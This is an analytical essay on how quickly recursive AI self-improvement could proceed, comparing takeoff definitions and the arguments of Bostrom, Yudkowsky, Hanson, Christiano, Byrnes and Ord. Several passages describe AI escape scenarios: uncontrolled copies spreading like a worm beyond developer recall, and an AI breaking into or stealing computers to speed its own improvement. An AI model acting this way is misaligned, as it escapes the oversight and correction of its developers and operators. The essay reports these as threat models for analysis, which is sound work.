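# How fast AI self-improvement could run, and what changes if copies of the AI are already widespread

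## What is being timed, and what counts as a copy

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. If the process speeds up, AI could move from about human ability to far beyond it in a short time. Estimates of that time range from hours to many years, partly because people disagree about how research works and partly because they are timing different things.

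The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess.

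He had made a looser version of the argument six years earlier. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes Good in 1959 writing of a machine "good enough" to work on designing a better one. This is a weaker requirement, since the loop needs an AI that is good at AI research, even if it is poor at law or cooking.

Good overstated his case in 1965 when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it may not if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits the loop. For example, if one machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the improvement keeps halving, then every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

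### From helping with research to doing all of it

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different degrees of automation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says "We are not there yet." Someone using Ord's sense could have said in the same month that recursive self-improvement was well under way without disagreeing with Anthropic about any fact. The broad sense is more useful for questions of speed, because self-improvement can start to accelerate long before AI does all the work.

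The Anthropic essay describes the steps the company went through. Until 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. Then chatbots produced short pieces of code, which people copied into their editors. From 2025, coding agents (models that can edit files themselves) wrote whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose most of the problems and judged which results to trust. The remaining step is what Anthropic calls "closing the loop". Each version of Claude could then come from the previous one "without human involvement", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

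*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes AI self-improvement as a loop that runs through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. It is a loop because the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. For example, an AI that makes training code run faster shortens the wait for its own successor, if only slightly, while an AI that writes a better spam filter doesn't advance AI research.

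### Why copying is cheap and training is not

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, computers pass enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. To run the trained model, a computer loads the weights, takes in a question or task, and calculates a response. Running the model doesn't ordinarily change the weights.

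The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same weights can answer questions in a chat window or, in a different harness, spend a night repairing a program. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists harnesses among the things AI agents already help design. The self-improvement loop can therefore run without retraining, because a better harness can get more out of unchanged weights.

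Training takes a lot of computation because the model has to process all the training data, and the work grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data, whereas a single response involves only the text at hand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, roughly estimated in 2025 that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs (the specialised chips that do this arithmetic), while one running instance needs a few dozen. For example, a developer who trained a model on 20,000 chips and needs 40 chips for each copy could run 500 copies on the same chips the day training ends.

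A copy here is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run from the same weights. Making another means duplicating a file and loading it onto suitable hardware, whereas training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name, lists among the advantages of machines over people that each new copy starts out fully formed, with all the knowledge its predecessors had.

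Even though the weights file could be stored on a million disks, the number of copies at work still depends on how many chips are free to run them. If a model does its best work only by computing for a long time on each task, every copy ties up more hardware, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that the developer can then serve fewer copies at once.

### Where the clock starts and stops

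A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from one stated level of ability to a much higher one. The best-known way of timing it comes from Bostrom's book of 2014, which starts the clock at human-level machine intelligence and stops it at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his bands:

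- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years
- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days

A takeoff lasting weeks falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate bands. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likelier than a slow one, mainly because he expected the effort going into AI research to surge once AI supplied much of it. He used "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. On his graph, crossover comes some way after human level, so part of the period he was timing may pass before the system reaches it.

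Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. That period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Another period runs from the full automation of AI research to superintelligence. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that some experts expect this period alone to last a decade or more, because they think algorithms, hardware or data will hold progress back.

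A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice matters. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January of some year. Two years later, it does all the work of AI research. Six months after that, it can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and three months later it is superintelligent.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length of "takeoff" |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% of them | 2 years 6 months |
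| AI does all AI research | Superintelligence | 9 months |
| Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 3 months |

Three people who agree on every date in this history could report takeoff lengths that differ by a factor of ten if they define takeoff differently. Other dates would show the same pattern whenever progress accelerates, because a measurement that starts later covers only the fastest part. The gap between definitions is therefore widest in the cases that worry people most.

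Davidson's 2023 forecasts also varied with which tasks he counted. He gave about a 50% chance that going from 20% to 100% of tasks across the economy would take less than three years, but only about a 30% chance for tasks in AI research and development. The second estimate was lower because he expected AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so the period measured by research tasks starts sooner and lasts longer. His best guess for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence was under a year, unless people chose to go slower.

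Authors also use labels such as "fast" for different lengths of time. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI. The median answer was 10%, which they treat as a low probability for a "fast takeoff". In Bostrom's own book, a two-year takeoff counts as moderate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, uses "fast" for anything from minutes to months.

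The economist's version measures world output rather than levels of ability. Sarma and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. A takeoff could be slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's if weaker AI transformed the economy over several years and a laboratory then went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few days.

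That last case depends on the difference between what an AI can do and what it has visibly done. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) stresses that takeoff speed measures the rise in the systems' intelligence, whether or not the outside world notices. Sarma and colleagues add that perceived progress can differ from actual progress when the gains happen inside a laboratory before anyone outside has the new system. Customers who see only finished releases may see a single jump where the developer's staff saw months of steady improvement.

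### Internal, deployed and uncontrolled copies

How sudden a jump looks, and what anyone can do about it, therefore depends on which copies have changed.

Internal copies run in the developer's own data centres and do the developer's own work, such as tracking down a fault in one of Anthropic's training runs. A developer can have many of these copies before the public has access to any. For example, charts in the Anthropic essay have one entry for Claude Mythos Preview when only staff had access and another for its release.

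Deployed copies work for customers with the developer's permission, and the developer can update or withdraw them. The assistant that answers questions on a shop's website is usually a deployed copy. Its weights sit in data centres controlled by the developer or a business partner, even if people use it from millions of phones. The phones only send and receive messages.

Uncontrolled copies run where neither the developer nor any lawful operator can update or stop them. They resemble a computer worm, a program that installs itself on one machine after another and that its author cannot recall. The idea of AI spreading this way first appeared in fiction. Muehlhauser's timeline includes Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, about a program that learns to break into computers, spreads through them, and only later discovers how to make itself more intelligent. A less exotic case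 would be a thief running stolen weights on hijacked servers. Although the thief could switch these copies off, they would still be uncontrolled because the thief is not a lawful operator.

Models whose weights anyone may download do not fit any of these descriptions neatly. The developer cannot recall the downloaded files, but the owner of a computer running a copy can shut that copy down at any moment.

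If an AI has "already replicated across networks" when a sudden jump in ability comes, the existing copies do not improve automatically, because each runs on the weights loaded on its own machines. If internal copies train a much better successor, the assistant on the shop's website stays the same until the developer replaces the weights behind it, which the developer can decide not to do. Replacing them changes every copy served from those weights together.

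An uncontrolled copy receives no such update. It keeps the weights it started with unless it, or someone helping it, gets the new file or finds enough computing power to train it further. But once it has the means to improve, no developer can withhold the improvement or withdraw it afterwards. So an AI with ten million deployed copies could be far more widespread than one with a hundred uncontrolled copies and still be far easier to recall.

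## Why some expected hours, days or weeks

The shortest estimates of takeoff come mainly from three writers, each with a different reason. Nick Bostrom expected far more effort to go into AI once it reached human level, without the work getting much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an AI that could improve its own software to find one improvement after another. He set out his views in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why* that December, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that somebody will discover a far more efficient kind of AI, which will then need very little work to become superintelligent.

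| Who | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Probably minutes to days, or months to years |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI that can strongly improve itself and keep doing so | AI far smarter than anything else around | Weeks or hours |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Self-improvement that does not level off | Superintelligence | Anything from seconds to years |
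| Byrnes, 2025 | A new kind of AI that still looks irrelevant | Superintelligence | Two years at most, possibly less than a week |

None of the three rested his argument on the shortest timescales. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff of two years would serve his argument just as well. Critics have tended to attack the shorter version, but refuting it would not rule out a two-year takeoff. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, for example, disputes the idea that an AI could go from one person's abilities to those of a whole civilisation in days or hours.

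Yudkowsky leaned towards short takeoff times partly because he measured them in computer steps. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. He called the whole range from a week to a century "a narrow window". If a takeoff could need almost any number of steps, it would be a coincidence if the number fell inside that window, so people would probably experience the takeoff as very fast if it happened at all. This calculation shows how many steps fit into a week, but nobody knew how many an AI would need or how long it would have to wait for experiments.

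### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom described takeoff with a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of progress is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. This equation is true by definition, so the argument is about how effort and difficulty change once AI reaches human level.

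For example, say that human-level AI scores 1, superintelligence scores 100, and research at the start raises the score by 1 a year. The time from 1 to 100 then depends on who does the research and whether it gets harder:

| Who does the research | Difficulty | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People, at a constant rate | Stays the same | 99 years |
| The AI, in proportion to its score | Doubles each time the score doubles | 99 years |
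| The AI, in proportion to its score | Stays the same | 4.6 years |
| The AI, in proportion to its score | Halves each time the score doubles | 1 year |

Handing the research to the AI makes no difference in the second row, because the problems get harder as fast as the AI gets better. Even the fastest case takes a year, so a takeoff of days would require something these cases don't include.

Bostrom suggested that existing hardware could make self-improvement this fast. If the first human-level AI runs on a small part of the world's computing power, its owner can buy or rent more. If the owner gets 100 times as many chips on the day the AI reaches human level, and the extra copies do 100 times as much research, the 4.6 years in the third row shrink to 17 days. Bostrom also suggested that an AI that could read quickly and understand what it read might absorb the whole internet soon after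 reaching human level, and become much more capable without any new research.

Some readers of Bostrom's book found this unconvincing. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI that could read very fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The same objection applies to hardware, since a developer who could improve an AI cheaply by buying more chips would probably have done so earlier.

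Today's models support the objection about reading, because developers train them on a large part of the internet from the start. The hardware point still holds, but in a weaker form. The chips used to train a leading model can run hundreds of copies of it as soon as training ends, but this was also true of the previous model. The new copies would produce a sudden jump only if the older ones were nearly useless for research and the new ones were very good at it.

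Bostrom also expected effort to rise, first because people would invest heavily in a promising technology and then because the AI would do the work itself. But more money doesn't reliably speed up a technology. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress in the field and finds surprisingly little connection.

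The second source of effort matters only if the AI does a large share of the work. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, this saves them 0.05% of their time and speeds up the next improvement by about as much, which is too little to notice. AI at the leading developers is well past this stage. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, so this part of Bostrom's account fits today's models better than it fitted any software of 2014.

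### Yudkowsky's cascade

Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing in 2001. The fullest early argument about the idea was Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, which began on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, it continued in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Yudkowsky called the sudden rise he expected "foom".

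He compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who puts $100 into bonds at 10% and spends the interest has received $500 in interest after 50 years and still has the original $100. Someone who reinvests the interest has about $11,700. He thought human researchers are like the first investor. They have discovered a great deal, but they can't use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains. An AI could use each discovery about intelligence to improve the mind that makes the next one.

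How quickly this builds up depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it gains. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of them came from slow radioactive decays. If they had all appeared immediately, with the same average of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

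Yudkowsky expected an AI to choose short rounds of improvement. An AI that improved by 0.1% every hour would be more than 6,000 times better after a year, whereas a year-long project might make it only 100 times better. The AI would therefore rewrite its software, or rent or steal computers, before it tried to build a chip factory. This is why he expected self-improvement to take hours or weeks. That estimate requires quick software improvements to keep coming until the AI is far ahead of people.

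He had in mind an AI whose abilities lay in code that it could read and rewrite. The abilities of today's models lie mostly in their weights, and nobody knows how to make a model generally smarter by reading and correcting those numbers. An AI can rewrite its harness in an afternoon and benefit the same day. It can also rewrite the code that trains its successor, but then it has to wait for a training run, which takes weeks or months for a leading model.

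Yudkowsky also thought a slow self-improver could speed up by taking over more computers. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make its planned improvements. If it broke into badly defended computers and gained 5,000 times as much computing power, and all of it helped, the work would take less than four days. But he suggested that with a mediocre algorithm, 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast, so the work would still take five years. Ordinary computers would also be of little use to one of today's leading models, since each copy needs dozens of specialised chips working closely together.

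### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the improvements would keep coming was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down as our ancestors got smarter. But he pointed out that it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he thought most of the difference in ability came from better "algorithms" in the brain.

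Natural selection did this by trial and error, with no understanding of brains. An AI that understood its own design, and got better at designing as it went, should do it much faster. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stop improving, as every AI had so far, or get past that point and improve faster and faster. He thought few would improve slowly and steadily for long.

The evolutionary record counts against the idea that intelligence gets drastically harder to improve anywhere below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, and Yudkowsky himself called his comparison of the intervals "incredibly oversimplified". It also doesn't give a figure in days. Evolution took millions of years, and converting that to computer time depends on how much faster an AI researcher would be, which is disputed.

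Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, read the same history differently in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and having offspring, not for skill at science or technology, so they could remain hopeless at science even if fairly small changes to their brains would have helped. Once such skills began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, those abilities improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to leave a large, easy improvement untouched for years. Christiano therefore saw less reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

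### Hanson's objection: progress is spread out

Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would bring very fast change. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy, which now doubles in roughly two decades, would double in between a month and a year. But Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one project to leave everyone else behind.

Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky and colleagues opens with his post "Fund UberTool?", which imagines a company that plans to keep building tools to help it build better tools, until it can take over one industry after another. Another early post, "Engelbart as UberTool?", discusses a real plan of this kind from the 1960s. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, led a team that built computer tools to make people better at intellectual work, including building such tools. The tools were impressive, but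 the team didn't race ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson thought this was typical. Most progress comes from very many small innovations by different people, and each group gains more from others' discoveries than from its own. Firms also sell, copy and leak their ideas. An AI in one laboratory would therefore be one contributor among many, even if it were as good as a human researcher.

Yudkowsky could reply that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains. Faster document editing leaves the hardest part of research as hard as before, whereas an AI that does the research can improve at every part of it. That difference is real, but it leaves open how many separate innovations lie between human level and superintelligence. If there are thousands, a single project would still have to find most of them by itself to pull far ahead.

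The history of AI since 2008 partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky dismissed the Cyc project's approach of typing in facts by hand, and general learning methods have since beaten it. But he also expected a well-designed AI to need only a few programmer-teachers at first, and a large pool of data later. Developers instead needed enormous amounts of human writing, tens of thousands of chips, and many years of published research by thousands of people. Rival companies have also tended to match one another's advances within months, as Hanson would have expected.

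Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about what a slower foom would mean in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*. Hanson suggested that if a takeoff lasted two years and people noticed the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Another commenter added that an accelerating AI would look unimpressive for most of the two years, so there might be little to notice until near the end.

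### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of scanned human brains, so his version of the argument looked dated once machine learning began advancing quickly. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano then became the main defender of gradual takeoff.

Christiano's central point is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. An AI that made research ten times as fast would be worth a fortune, as would one that made it 100 times as fast, but the slower one would probably be easier to build, so it should come first. An AI that doubled the speed should come even earlier. These weaker AIs would already have changed the world by the time the most capable one was built.

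The same reasoning makes it unlikely that AI's abilities would double in a day when AI first takes over its own development. Suppose people working alone would double AI's abilities every year, and that progress is proportional to effort. When AI does as much research as people, total effort has doubled and the next doubling takes six months. For it to take a day, AI would have to do over 360 times as much research as people, and it would have been doing half the research long before that. Abilities could still double in a day later, after doublings that took months and then weeks.

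This works only if the ability to do research rises fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky thought an AI might be more like an engine that barely moves until the last part is in place. Real steam engines improved gradually. The early ones were inefficient pumps, and inventors worked on them for about a century before one could pull a train. But a technology can improve gradually after its invention and still start with a very large jump. The first nuclear weapons were crude by later standards, and one of them was enough to destroy a city.

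Large language models have so far looked more like the steam engine, because developers found each version worth using before the next one arrived. Christiano argues in *paulfchristiano's Shortform* that time passing without a jump should itself lower our confidence that one will come. In his example, Alice expects the world to end on a fixed date, while Bob thinks it could end at any moment up to then. Alice is certain the world will survive to the halfway point and Bob gives that a 50% chance, so if it does survive, the odds shift by a factor of two in Alice's favour.

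The comparison is fair to someone who expected a jump from systems like today's, but weaker against someone who expects it from a different kind of AI. Christiano isn't certain either. Alexander's 2022 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* put Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Byrnes thinks that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI will. He takes the human brain as evidence that this is possible. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times, with a design simple enough to fit into our genes. The brain evolved for life on the savannah, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has discovered yet.

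In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once the discovery is made, one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI of this kind, with less than a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language model of 2022. Turning a version that looks irrelevant into superintelligence might then take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which a team of 15 could do in two years or less. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario about language models.

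Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because the AI he describes would have to work most things out for itself instead of learning mainly by imitating people. It would learn more like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A language model gets good quickly by learning from human writing, but may then struggle to go beyond it. Byrnes's AI might look useless for a long time, but if it could reach human level, the same method would probably carry it further with little extra research.

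Training to adult human level might take a couple of weeks on about ten data-centre chips. A single training run could then start with an AI that nobody had heard of and end with a superintelligent one, which is why Byrnes expects a takeoff of less than a week. He expects what Bostrom calls recalcitrance to be very low, so progress can be fast without more effort. Recursive self-improvement might shorten the takeoff further, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks most of the leap would already have happened by the time the AI was good enough at research to improve itself.

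The first reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* applies Christiano's argument to the new algorithm. According to the reply, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone should be able to train a less efficient version on a huge cluster, and that version could already automate much of AI research. Researchers could also make an early version useful sooner by combining it with a language model or training it on human writing. Even a simple idea can take a long time to get right. Modern language models took many years to develop, even though someone could explain their core in 30 pages.

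In Go, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours of a single training run. But Go programs as a whole took many years to get through the human range. The reply estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough to reach human level, a strongly superhuman AI would need 300 to 3,000, which a large company could find immediately. If the first human-level version already fills the largest cluster in the world, the same increase could require years of building data centres.

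The disagreement is mainly about how inefficient the first working version would be. Byrnes says he can't think of anything that would hold the algorithm back once it had started to do impressive things. The reply is that an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain, and that closing this gap would take time. Neither side can measure the efficiency of an algorithm that doesn't exist. But new AI methods have usually started out inefficient, so I would want more evidence than the example of the brain before accepting a figure as low as 30 person-years.

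Byrnes also considers why nobody has found a much better algorithm if one exists. He admits that breakthroughs of this size are rare in technologies that could make people rich, but says some simple ideas do come late, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He adds that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated, and gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote despite a $1 million prize. He expects language models to be no more than handy tools in the search for the new algorithm. If they find it themselves, AI research may already be moving very fast, and the new algorithm would arrive in a world quite unlike today's.

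Byrnes has conceded some points about language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, he said that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to predict them. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau", because a chess engine can keep getting better at chess without becoming good at anything else. He still expected them to struggle in areas where people had left little for them to learn from, and a different kind of AI to overtake them. In 2025 he had guessed that this other kind would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

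## How long one round of improvement takes

Byrnes could imagine a takeoff of less than a week because, in his scenario, most of it happens during a single training run. Today's language models improve in many smaller steps, so the total time depends on how long each step takes. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, calls the time one round of the improvement loop takes its "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argued in August 2026 that people modelling AI self-improvement had neglected it.

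Suppose an AI has to become 1,000 times better by some measure, and each round of the loop makes it twice as good. Ten doublings multiply its ability by 1,024, so it needs ten rounds. If the first round takes 30 days, the total depends on how quickly the later ones shrink:

| Length of each round | The tenth round takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 10% shorter than the one before | 12 days | 195 days |
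| Half as long as the one before | 84 minutes | 60 days |

The ten rounds would have to average about 17 hours each to finish in one week. Making each round shorter than the last can't achieve this if the first round alone takes more than a week, as it does even in the bottom row.

How long each round can take also depends on the gain per round. To become a thousand times better in a week, an AI that improves by 10% per round needs 73 rounds, which leaves 2.3 hours for each. If each round makes it ten times better, it needs only three, and each can take 56 hours.

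### When the rounds shrink towards zero

In some models of self-improvement, AI's abilities grow faster and faster, approaching infinity at a particular date (a vertical asymptote on a graph). Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Such a model must stop being accurate before that date, but abilities could rise enormously before it does.

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately speeds up the next. If an AI starts with a score of 1 and its rate of progress per month equals the square of its score, continuous feedback takes the score to infinity after one month. If each gain instead takes effect only at the end of a month-long round, the score is finite on every date, though it still grows extremely fast. It is 2 after one month, 6 after two, 42 after three and more than 3 million after five.

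Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for an asymptote when improvement comes in rounds. Call the lengths of the rounds T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and the gains in ability G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on. Ability reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit

The condition on time means that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period. Rounds of 30 days, 15 days, 7.5 days and so on satisfy it, because their total never exceeds 60 days. The condition on gains is weak enough that the gains can shrink from round to round, as long as their total eventually passes every finite number. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are enough, because their sum grows without limit, although very slowly.

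An asymptote is a poor guide to how fast the early rounds go. If the nth round takes 30/n days (30, 15, 10, 7.5 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the first round takes 30 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the total approaches an asymptote at 300 days. Yet the first ten rounds take 88 days in the first series and 195 in the second. The second series has the shorter total only after more than 12,000 rounds, by which time the abilities of any real AI would have run into some other limit.

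Someone living through an explosion would also struggle to tell whether it was heading for an asymptote. Ord points out that if ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth rates could keep rising in this way forever without an asymptote, even though one might seem to be approaching.

### Solomonoff's faster computers

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, contains an early version of this idea. Ord retells it in its simplest form. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs take over the research that keeps this going. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the AIs running on them, so the next doubling takes only one year and the one after that takes half a year. The total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed.

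Solomonoff's own model was about cost, and its timescales were mostly longer. In 1985 the price of computing halved about every four years. He imagined developers buying AI researchers to add to the human ones. More researchers would make computing cheaper sooner, so the same budget would buy still more of them. Counting from when the buying starts, the model reaches infinity after:

- 4.6 years, if a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the world's computer scientists supply
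- 11 years, if it buys a tenth as much
- 21.5 years, if it buys a hundredth as much

Solomonoff took the infinities as a sign that his equations would eventually fail, but he thought research capacity was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

The model's weak point is that it leaves out how long it takes to make a chip. Researchers who think 1,000 times as fast can finish a design sooner, but they still have to wait for a factory to make the chip. Ord adds that each generation of chips has needed more researchers and more money than the last.

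### A shortest possible round

Ord thinks every real loop has a minimum time per round that no amount of intelligence can remove. Even a tiny minimum rules out an asymptote, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date.

A minimum round length has less effect on the time to a thousandfold gain than on growth afterwards. If each round doubles ability, that gain takes ten rounds. If the first round takes 30 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the ten take 60 days in total. They take 63 days if no round can be shorter than one day, and 88 if the minimum is five days. With the five-day minimum, ability then keeps doubling every five days instead of every few minutes.

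Ord therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases:

- People do the research and ability grows exponentially, for example by doubling every year.
- AI does more and more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before, with a doubling every week, say.
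- Improvements start to run out, and ability levels off.

The last phase could come well before AI reaches any ultimate limit on intelligence, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have their own limits. Ord also warns that AI could be dangerous without any acceleration of this kind. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed the same, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

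### From new harnesses to new chips

How short the minimum is depends on what the AI is changing. Ord's own examples run from seconds for redesigning a harness to decades for inventing a new way to manufacture chips. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough ranking:

| What changes | Time for one round | What it can achieve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Minutes to days | Gets more out of the same model |
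| Weights, through fine-tuning | Hours to days for a small model | Improves the model at chosen tasks |
| Weights, through large-scale reinforcement learning | Weeks to months for a leading model | Large gains, mainly where a computer can check the answers |
| A newly pretrained model | About three months, plus preparation | Gains across nearly all tasks |
| Chips | A year or more | Makes every other kind of improvement cheaper |

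**Harnesses.** Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, describes a system called AIDE² that worked on its own for eight days and found seven improvements without changing the underlying model. Another system, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming on real software, from 60% to 85.6%, also without changing the model.

An AI may need only seconds to write a new harness, but it then has to test whether the harness works. In one set of results that Huxiu cites, testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement. If an AI's tasks each take an hour, it needs at least an hour to see whether a new harness helps.

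ELITE removed almost two-thirds of its failures without changing its weights, which is a large gain. But it could not do this many more times, and a harness can't make up for everything a model doesn't know or can't work out. Ord thinks that an agent that kept redesigning its own harness would make some progress and then run out of useful changes, unless something also improved the model.

An AI may be able to edit its weights almost as quickly. In experiments on a method called Self-Rewriting, a fairly small model with 27 billion weights edited them directly over eight rounds, and its score on unseen maths problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves. If the method worked on a leading model, it would avoid the need for long training runs, but the gain in these experiments averaged less than one percentage point per round, far short of a doubling.

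**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a limited set of examples. In *FlowEdit* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights in about 15 hours on two chips. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), four small models took between 48 and 390 hours to train from scratch, but only one to ten hours to fine-tune.

A 15-hour round would be short enough for the one-week takeoff if it doubled the AI's general ability, but fine-tuning rarely comes close to that. It is good at teaching a model a format, a style or a narrow skill that builds on what the model already knows, and repeating it on the same examples soon stops helping.

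In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. It usually takes longer than fine-tuning on ready-made examples, because the model has to produce the attempts first. For *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), researchers put small models of three sizes through several kinds of training on a single four-chip workstation. This took about 15 days, and reinforcement learning was the stage that used the most compute.

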